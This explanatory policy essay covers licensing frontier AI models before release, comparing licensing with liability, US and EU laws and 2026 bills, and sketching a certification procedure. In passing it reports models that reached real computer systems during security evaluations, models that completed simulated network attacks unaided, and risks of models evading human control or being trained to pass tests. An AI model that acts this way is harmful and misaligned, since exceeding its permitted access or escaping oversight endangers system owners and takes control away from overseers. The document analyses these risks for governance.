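# Licensing frontier AI models before release, and the pressure of competition between states

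## What is a pre-deployment licence for an AI model?

A pre-deployment licence is government permission that a developer must by law obtain before releasing an AI model. Aircraft makers, drug companies and banks already work under similar rules, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed extending them to the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, no US statute does so, although the federal government began controlling some releases by other means that year. The term "licensing" covers several arrangements that differ in what needs permission, when it is needed, and what happens if the authority does nothing.

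### Frontier models and the stages of their life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability so far. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a program that only searches for toxic compounds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, adds the condition that the model could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such capabilities. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

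A law needs something that people can measure. Most drafters have reached for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, compares several attempts:

| Measure | Models covered |
|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023), interim test | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
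| California bill SB 1047, version of May 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or performance to match a 2024 model trained on that much |
| California bill SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, plus some costly adaptations of such models |
| EU AI Act | "High impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can also designate models |

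A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and so can tell early whether the rule will apply. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more models over time. The "or" in California's May 2024 text was meant to cover those models, whereas the "and" in the final text exempted cheap models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, instead tied coverage to a developer's spending on AI research and development, according to Rep. Obernolte's office.

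A government could in principle require permission at any stage of a model's life. The first stage is training. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a developer starts with a structure of random numbers and uses thousands of specialised chips to feed it data until it becomes a program that can write software or pass the bar exam. The finished numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model.

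Internal deployment comes next, when the developer uses the model inside the company, before or without public release. A limited release then opens the model to chosen testers or customers. With general release, anyone may use it through a website or a programming interface, but the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can still monitor use, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Outsiders can already learn from the model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2023, Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT this way for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues cite this example but note that the method did not match the larger model's abilities.

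The last stage, which many models never reach, is publishing the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

These stages overlap in practice. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, so the limited release became a public one that Meta had not chosen. The line between internal deployment and release is also blurred, because a company might sell things produced with a model that it never releases. Most proposals for a "deployment" licence concern general release, and a licence with that scope would not cover the earlier stages.

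### What makes a rule a licence

A licence in the strict sense is mandatory, must be obtained before the act, and can be refused by the authority. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a system, uses the term "approval regulation" for a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Several weaker instruments share one or two of these features, and public debate often confuses them with licensing.

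A disclosure law requires a developer to publish certain information, but the developer doesn't need an official's approval to release its model. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws of this kind, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

Through registration, the government learns which models or companies exist. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, worked this way. Companies developing or intending to develop models above the compute threshold had to report to the Commerce Department, but the order did not require them to get the department's approval before release.

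In a voluntary review, a government tests a model before release, but the developer may decline the test and the government has no formal power to refuse the release. The Trump administration's framework of August 2026 is formally voluntary. It applies to "covered frontier models", which an executive order of June 2026 defined as models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The usual term for this situation is de facto licensing, in which a government controls releases through pressure or legal powers created for other purposes, without a statute that creates a licence.

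In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's practices against a standard. The original FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to undergo independent assessments of this kind. An auditor's report may embarrass a company or lead to a fine, but the auditor does not decide whether the company can release the model.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, whereas a licence is required before an activity begins. Senator Lindsey Graham illustrated the difference at a hearing in May 2023, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said that a person hurt by a faulty ladder can sue the company that made it, but that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without first getting a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fines for breaking safety rules resemble liability in this respect, since a regulator imposes them after the breach.

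A power to block is very similar to a licence, but it lets a model be released unless an official objects in time, whereas a licence keeps the model in the laboratory until an official approves it. The two work similarly when the authority is quick and well staffed, but differ when it is slow. US drug law has included some of both. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 statute gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962.

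The authority can usually revoke a licence too. This power is useful when a model runs on its developer's servers, but it has little effect once an open-weight model is released, because other people already have copies. For those models, the authority has to rely on its decision before release.

### What the permission attaches to

The simplest kind of licence covers the model itself. The developer applies once the model is finished, shows that it meets safety standards, and receives permission to release it widely. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to drug regulation, where a company can sell a medicine only after proper testing.

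A government can also license the developer, much as it licenses a bank. The company may then release successive models for as long as it keeps up certain practices. The authority doesn't have to decide on every new version, but it examines each one less directly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a related argument about regulation in general, that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

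A licence for a training run comes even earlier. Under the design in *Certified Safe*, a firm would need a "Training Authorization" before training a model above a compute threshold. To get it, the firm would have to specify the model and a timeline, estimate how capabilities will progress, and let the regulator verify the safety and security measures it has agreed to. The main reason for starting so early is that a deployment licence would come too late to help if a rival state had already stolen the weights from a poorly secured cluster. There is a precedent in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

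These permissions can be combined. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for a second to train a model there and, after training it, a third to offer it to customers. He also describes a simpler version with a single licence at deployment, which the authority would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely and securely.

An export licence, unlike a pre-deployment licence, governs whether a product may go to a foreign country or buyer. A developer may need one to sell a model abroad while remaining free to sell it at home. The distinction matters because export rules already exist. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI counts them, along with the Defense Production Act, among the most promising powers that the US government could use without a new law. But the institute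 judges that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman said he would first form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also revoke licences.

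The other witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, agreed at once that there should be one. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want one, but when Graham pressed her on whether such tools should need a licence, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham also told Altman that the United States would never quite get this right unless it did something about "the China part of it". Altman replied that there would have to be some standards or controls with global effect.

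In September 2023 the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for legislation, listed in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. The requirement extended beyond frontier models to models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The proposal was closer to licensing developers than licensing models, and the senators did not specify whether the body would rule on each release. Export controls appeared under a separate heading.

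*Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same year, was more hesitant about licensing than its later reputation might suggest. It presented licensing as the most preventive of several options, which also included voluntary certification and penalties from a supervisory authority. The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to a possibility of large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. It cautioned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It recommended that governments first invest in standards, model testing and expert staff, and raised the concern that premature rules would become fixed before anyone understood the technology well.

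### What has changed since

Political support for licensing fell and then partly returned. By May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a change in tone from his testimony two years earlier (Fortune, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government worried about overregulation and actively opposed to states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Yet in June 2026 that government effectively restricted the deployment of one group of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back a model temporarily. ARI, an advocacy group, calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

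Congress has since moved towards formal powers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. By early December there were three more proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

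Only the MONITOR Act would create a licence in the full sense, requiring approval before a model can be released. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, relies on standards and a blocking power. It would apply earlier in a model's life, however, because government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

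All of these remain proposals. As of early December 2026, no US federal or state statute requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model.

### Two objections

The first objection is that a government may lack the expertise to judge an application. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. If a government cannot hire enough such people, its licensing body might approve models it does not understand, refuse safe ones, or come to depend on the applicants for its opinions.

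The other objection is that a licensing decision takes time, and this review delay affects developers in the country that requires the licence but not their competitors elsewhere. If a rival state does not hold back its own models, the delay could shorten the licensing country's lead, which is the number of months by which its best models precede equally capable ones from abroad.

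## Why require permission before release instead of liability afterwards?

Whether licensing is worth its drawbacks depends on how well liability would work instead. Under liability, the usual arrangement, a company can release a product without needing permission but must pay if someone gets hurt. The case for treating frontier models differently has four premises: some harms would be too large for anyone to compensate, some releases cannot be undone, developers know more about their models than the public does, and firms that test less gain a competitive advantage.

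*Certified Safe* opens with a case from drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. Its control laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the drug was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic compound used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but more than 100 people died before they finished. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

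### The premises

Damages compensate for a harm only if the wrongdoer can pay and the victim is alive to be paid. The harms that advocates of licensing have in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack that disables a country's infrastructure, could fail both conditions. *Certified Safe* adds that the developer and its users collect most of the reward when a model succeeds, while the danger from a severe failure is spread over whole populations who had no part in the decision. A company weighing only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would.

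The second premise, that release is irreversible, is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them as inspectors recalled the bottles in 1937. Anderljung and colleagues point out that training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 but running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. They compare holding back dangerous weights to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

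That comparison also shows the limits of the premise, because most of the protection from a licence would be temporary, like an embargo. Anderljung and colleagues found that other groups commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years, even without access to the original weights. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, in November 2020, and outside researchers published a similarly capable open version two years later. Refusing a licence may therefore delay a capability without preventing it. The premise is weaker still for a model that its developer can withdraw, although withdrawal does not undo harm already done.

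The third premise is that the developer knows more about its model than outsiders do. It sees the training records, the internal tests and the failures, and decides which to publish. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute's safety index for 2025 found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the other four did no such tests or did them without reporting them.

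But developers often don't know what their models can do either. Anderljung and colleagues describe abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew, such as unscrambling words, and others that users discovered only after release, such as solving harder problems when asked to reason step by step. They also cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before finding out some of what it can do. If he is right, no amount of testing before release will find everything, and a licence based on those tests will sometimes approve a dangerous model. This is a reason to release models in stages, with a power to recall them, rather than rely on a single decision at release. For open weights, the same uncertainty is a reason for more caution before release.

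Thorough testing costs money and delays a launch, and a rival that skips it can reach customers first. Each firm may prefer that all of them test carefully and still have reason to cut corners, because its own restraint does not bind the others. *Certified Safe* cites a *Washington Post* report from July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed through tests to meet a launch date. ARI wrote in 2026 that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years. A licence would remove the advantage of cutting corners among the firms that need one, but it would not restrain rivals outside the regulator's reach.

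### Why liability gives a small developer too little reason for care

An example with invented numbers shows how the first premise undermines liability. Suppose a developer with assets of $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster costing $500 billion. A further round of tests and safeguards would cut that chance to 0.2% and cost the developer $500 million, including sales lost during the delay. Assume also that if the disaster happened, the courts would hold the developer responsible for all of it.

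| | Without the extra tests | With the extra tests | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Expected damage to everyone | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected loss to the developer | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |

The tests are worthwhile for society because they cost $500 million and avoid $4 billion of expected damage. But the developer can lose no more than the $10 billion it has, and victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $490 billion of damage. The tests therefore save the developer only $80 million in expected liability, so a firm that cares only about money will skip them.

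Harsher damages would not help, because the developer would still lose $10 billion if a court doubled the award to $1 trillion. The tests would pay for themselves only if the developer had at least $62.5 billion at stake, since 0.8% of $62.5 billion is $500 million. Some of the technology groups that build frontier models are worth more than that, and liability gives them a much stronger motive to test than it gives a start-up. In practice, firms of every size have a weaker motive than in the example, because victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, or a court may decide that the developer took reasonable care by the standards of the time.

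Compulsory insurance could fix part of this. Suppose the law required the developer to hold $100 billion of cover. A premium that matched the risk would be $1 billion without the tests and $200 million with them. Testing would then save $800 million and cost $500 million, so the developer would do it. This works only if insurers will offer that much cover and can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, which is much the same skill a licensing authority would need. Voluntary insurance would do less, because the developer would be paying to cover losses it would never have to bear.

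A licence instead makes the developer's earnings from a release depend on testing. Suppose the release would earn the developer $2 billion before the cost of testing, the tests cost $500 million, and the authority will refuse permission unless the developer has done them. The developer then earns $1.5 billion if it does the tests and nothing if it doesn't. Its incentive to test no longer depends on its assets or on the chance that a court will find it responsible.

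The argument for licensing also assumes that the required tests reduce risk enough to justify their cost. If the same $500 million of tests cut the chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.95%, they would avoid $250 million of expected damage, and the licence would force the developer to spend more than the tests were worth. Nobody can currently measure such small probabilities for a frontier model with any confidence. The argument from limited assets shows that liability alone can lead developers to take too little care, but not that any particular test is worth requiring.

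### What the power to refuse changes months earlier

Advocates expect most of a licence's benefit to come before anyone applies for it. A developer can treat a fine for breaking safety rules as a possible cost and weigh it against the chance of being caught. But refusal of a licence threatens the return on the whole investment, so a developer that might be refused has reason to ask at the start of a project what evidence it will need at the end.

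Requiring approval affects a developer's decisions long before release. The developer may hire testers while the model is still training, keep better records, or drop a design that would be hard to show is safe. It also has a reason to pay for research into testing methods, since a better test can win approval sooner. *Certified Safe* argues that approval regulation shifts incentives in this way, towards both safer products and better methods of producing evidence about them. The public gains knowledge that firms would otherwise have little reason to create or share.

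Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some rules give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, because the rules apply only to models known to have them. A licence avoids this problem if every model above some general threshold needs one and the applicant has to supply the evidence, because a developer that has not looked has nothing to submit.

The incentive depends on how well the authority can judge what developers submit. *Certified Safe* concedes that an applicant might falsify its results, or obtain approval for one model and deploy another. Developers might also learn to pass the tests without making their models safer, and would have little reason to do more than the tests require. A licence is therefore better seen as an addition to liability than as a replacement. An approved developer that can still be sued has some reason to address dangers the authority overlooked.

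### The evidence of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited set of vetted organisations access to its Mythos model, declining to release it to the public. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that the Mythos Preview version was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

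The episode supports the premise about information, since Anthropic knew what the model could do before the public did and controlled who could use it. It counts against a simple version of the premise about competition, because a company in a fierce commercial race gave up sales for safety when no law required it to. But CSIS concludes that the outcome depended entirely on the developer's disposition. No authority could have compelled the decision, and another company might have decided differently for commercial or strategic reasons.

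Other developers soon had models with similar or greater abilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions will do for a user. They better indicate what would follow if a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, because users could remove its safeguards themselves.

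Evidence about actual attacks took longer to appear. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Then on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers used software frameworks that let AI agents carry out the attacks. One of these frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

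So far, the autumn attacks described by the NCSC do not support the case for licensing's premise about harms too large to compensate. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they caused the kind of harm that societies already absorb and courts can already put a price on.

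These attacks do support the premise that a release can't be undone. The NCSC attributed their lower cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to a company's model). An earlier NCSC assessment had predicted that most threat groups would repurpose commercial and open-source models, and that releasing capable open models would probably make such tools easier to build. Once attackers have those models, nobody can take them away. But a licensing requirement for frontier models might well not have covered them, since a cheap open model is unlikely to be at the frontier. It would have helped only if the authority had refused to license models with such capabilities when those capabilities were new, and if the developers had been within its jurisdiction.

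It is harder to say how much comfort to take from the finding about good practice, because organisations have known about these measures for years and many still do not follow them. The finding also describes only the attacks of autumn 2026, and attackers may later get models as capable as the two that beat AISI's harder network. A week after reporting the rise, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. People who want to see damage before accepting a licence can point out that the measured harm is still modest. Those who think the damage would come too late to act on can answer that measured capability is growing quickly.

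Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Developers run such tests before and after release, so a licence required only for general release would come too late to prevent some accidents of this kind.

### What the existing laws cover

Legislators who rejected licensing still imposed duties on developers. CSIS's comparison shows that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act all require a developer to assess the severe risks of its model, take measures to reduce them, and publish a safety framework that explains how it does both. The laws differ more in how outsiders find out whether the developer has done this properly.

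| Law | Outside assessment | Deadline for reporting incidents | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | Removed from the bill |
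| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | Yes |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Expected of companies that sign the voluntary code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Yes |

These laws cover fewer models than their aims suggest. SB 53 and RAISE apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found that only three known models qualified: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Mythos was not among them, although outsiders can only estimate how much compute a developer has used. The EU's lower threshold covered about fifteen more.

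The laws also cover different harms. The American laws focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model with little human control, and loss of control over the model. Their thresholds for a catastrophe are 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The EU adds violations of fundamental rights, large-scale manipulation and harm to the environment.

The largest gap concerns what happens when the assessment comes out badly. A developer can accurately describe poor safety practices. ARI wrote in the summer of 2026 that no existing law required a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk. An early version of RAISE would have come close by forbidding developers to deploy high-risk models in the state, but legislators removed the provision. CSIS thinks legislators probably drop such provisions because of industry opposition and a concern that they are too prescriptive.

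Illinois's mandatory audits do the most to close the information gap. An outside evaluator must write a report identifying where the developer has failed to comply, and can face penalties for neglecting these duties. The audits help the public learn what a developer does, and a bad report would be useful evidence in a later lawsuit, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

The failed California bill SB 1047 combined the two approaches. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required safety plans and given developers a legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harms, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages if a breach of that duty caused such a harm. American courts already recognise a general duty of reasonable care, so the bill partly put existing law into statute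 and made it more specific. It would have made a successful lawsuit more likely, but a developer still could not have paid for a disaster larger than its assets.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, entity-based regulation, would cover any company that met a trigger such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it trains, tests, stores and uses its models. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way.

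Their first argument is that models are hard to define and count. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to new tools, so a rule that applies to each new model has to specify when a change produces a new one. A strict definition would require approval for trivial updates, while a loose one would let important changes through without it. Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047. Its abilities came partly from the time it spent reasoning before it answered.

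Another argument is that a licence for releasing a model could miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret from a careless laboratory and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Two models that are fairly harmless separately could become dangerous together if one is a skilled agent and the other has knowledge about biological weapons.

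Ball and Ramakrishnan also question the comparison with medicines. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it ships because of something its maker does, but a financial product can if the bank behind it fails. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it. This argument is persuasive for models that people use through a developer's servers, but less so for open weights, because publishing them ends most of the developer's control. Releasing open weights therefore resembles shipping a drug, and the authority's last chance to check the model is before release.

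Entity-based regulation can therefore be combined with licensing, because it specifies which companies the law covers but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the requirements could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences of the nuclear industry, and they do not choose between these. A legislature could adopt their trigger and require covered companies to obtain permission before a major release, but it would have to define "major", which would bring back some of the trouble they hoped to avoid.

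They acknowledge that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule aimed at the largest spenders will miss many of the firms that have them. They "do not have any very good answer" to this, beyond heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Judging by the cheap open models in the NCSC's report, the problem seems to have already begun in cybersecurity, in a mild form.

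### The reply that these tools are enough

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro accepts that concerns about models such as Mythos are legitimate but rejects licensing. Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared a possible review of AI models to drug approval. Castro thinks the comparison is wrong because a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a substance that enters the body. The United States generally lets people publish without permission and applies the law of fraud, defamation or incitement afterwards.

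The analogy with publishing explains why many Americans object to a licence in principle, but it fits some uses of a model much better than others. Someone who reads a book about burglary must still commit the burglary themselves, whereas in AISI's tests, models carried out the attack without human help. Penalties after misuse also fall mainly on the person who misused the model, who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The developer therefore has even less reason to take care than in the worked example.

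Castro's practical argument is stronger. On this view, computer systems were already insecure and frontier AI made them easier to exploit, so governments should improve cybersecurity and fund CAISI to test models in partnership with developers. The NCSC's evidence fits this view well. Better security would protect against attackers whatever model they used, including the open and foreign models that an American licence would not cover. A government could start immediately, without deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

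But it would not work equally well in every field. A company can patch a server in days, while protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer. Partnership with CAISI also depends on the developer agreeing to be tested and then acting on the results. Most major developers have agreed to testing so far, as Castro notes, which shows that governments can get much of the information they need without requiring a licence. The disagreement is about the rare case in which tests reveal a serious danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway. Castro would accept that risk to keep the government out of every other release, partly because officials could use the power to refuse a licence to punish companies they dislike. Supporters of licensing would accept some needless delay and some political risk so that the government could block a dangerous release.

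## How would a licensing authority reach a decision?

To stop a release in that rare case, an authority would need a procedure that can tell the dangerous model from many harmless ones, and it would have to put every applicant through it. *Certified Safe* offers the most detailed design, which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. The choice is easy to understand because, by the paper's count, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year.

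To illustrate the steps, suppose that an invented company, Northfield, plans to train a general-purpose model, Heron, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and hopes to sell access to it within a year.

### Does the model need a licence?

The authority first has to decide whether the law covers Heron. Legislators can set the threshold by training compute, the developer's size or what the model can do in tests. Four invented models show how much the choice matters.

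| Model | Above 10²⁶ operations? | Above 10²⁵ operations and from a large developer? | Dangerous in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, large developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An efficient rival: 6 × 10²⁵ operations, large developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| A start-up's model, distilled from Heron: 8 × 10²⁴ operations | No | No | Yes |
| A clumsily trained model: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, large developer | Yes | Yes | No |

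The mixed test in the middle column comes from the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published for legislators in June. The test would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Models like the efficient rival already exist. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, but the thresholds in California's and New York's laws would miss them. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, so an authority that relied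 on outsiders' figures might not have noticed that the models fell below the thresholds.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same weakness in its July text. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending, but none applies unless the developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official could raise that number by regulation but not lower it, so covering efficient models that fall below it would take another act of Congress.

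Revenue and spending are easier to check than compute, since they appear in a company's accounts, and small firms can be confident that they are exempt. But the FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but had nothing on sale would escape most of the bill's duties, even if it were using a very capable model internally. Anthropic's version would cover that laboratory because it requires a developer to meet only one of the two thresholds.

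A capability threshold comes closest to what legislators care about, but nobody knows whether the law applies to a model until someone has tested it. Measured capability therefore cannot determine who needs permission to train, because the model does not exist yet. Anthropic keeps a compute threshold for now and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

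An authority could combine the two. Models above a fairly low compute or spending threshold would take a short standard test, and the results would determine which ones go through the full procedure. The clumsily trained model would then leave the process early. The start-up's distilled model would still escape testing, unless the authority set the first threshold so low that it also caught many harmless models. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of compute as a filter among the five main challenges for its own scheme and recommends research into better filters.

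### From application to evidence

Heron is above every threshold, so Northfield applies for a Training Authorization before training starts. While Heron is training under supervision, the authority draws up a "Certification Basis", a list of specific requirements that the finished model must meet before release. Northfield proposes a certification plan, made up of experiments to show that Heron meets each requirement.

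One requirement might be that Heron gives a person without biological training no significant help towards making a pathogen. Northfield could propose to give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills, and compare those who use Heron with those who have only a search engine. Another requirement might be that Heron stays inside a closed test network even when it has a way out.

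Writing the list during training lets Northfield learn what it must prove while it can still change the model, and lets the authority add a requirement if an early version turns out to have an unexpected ability. But it also gives Northfield time to train Heron for the agreed tests, so the authority would need to keep some variants of the tests secret.

Northfield performs the experiments after training, and the authority verifies them and checks the results against the list. Other American proposals give more of this work to outsiders. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would have CAISI evaluate the models. The FRONTIER Act would make the very largest developers hire private verifiers, which would need a government licence. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix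 it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, so its main reason to be careful would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

Whoever runs the evaluation will lack some of the necessary tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of OpenAI's blueprint and found no agreed method for measuring loss of control, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed methods. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

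A licensing authority could write "the model must remain under human control" into Heron's Certification Basis, but neither the authority nor Northfield would know which experiment could show that. The authority would then have to refuse every model, drop the requirement or accept weak evidence. I expect most authorities would accept weak evidence, since the other choices are hard to defend in public.

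### How much proof is enough?

Suppose one requirement is that Heron's safeguards fail in no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get help with a dangerous pathogen. If testers make 100 attempts and none succeeds, that is only weak evidence that Heron meets the limit, because safeguards that fail 1% of the time would pass the same test more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that Heron meets the limit, the testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

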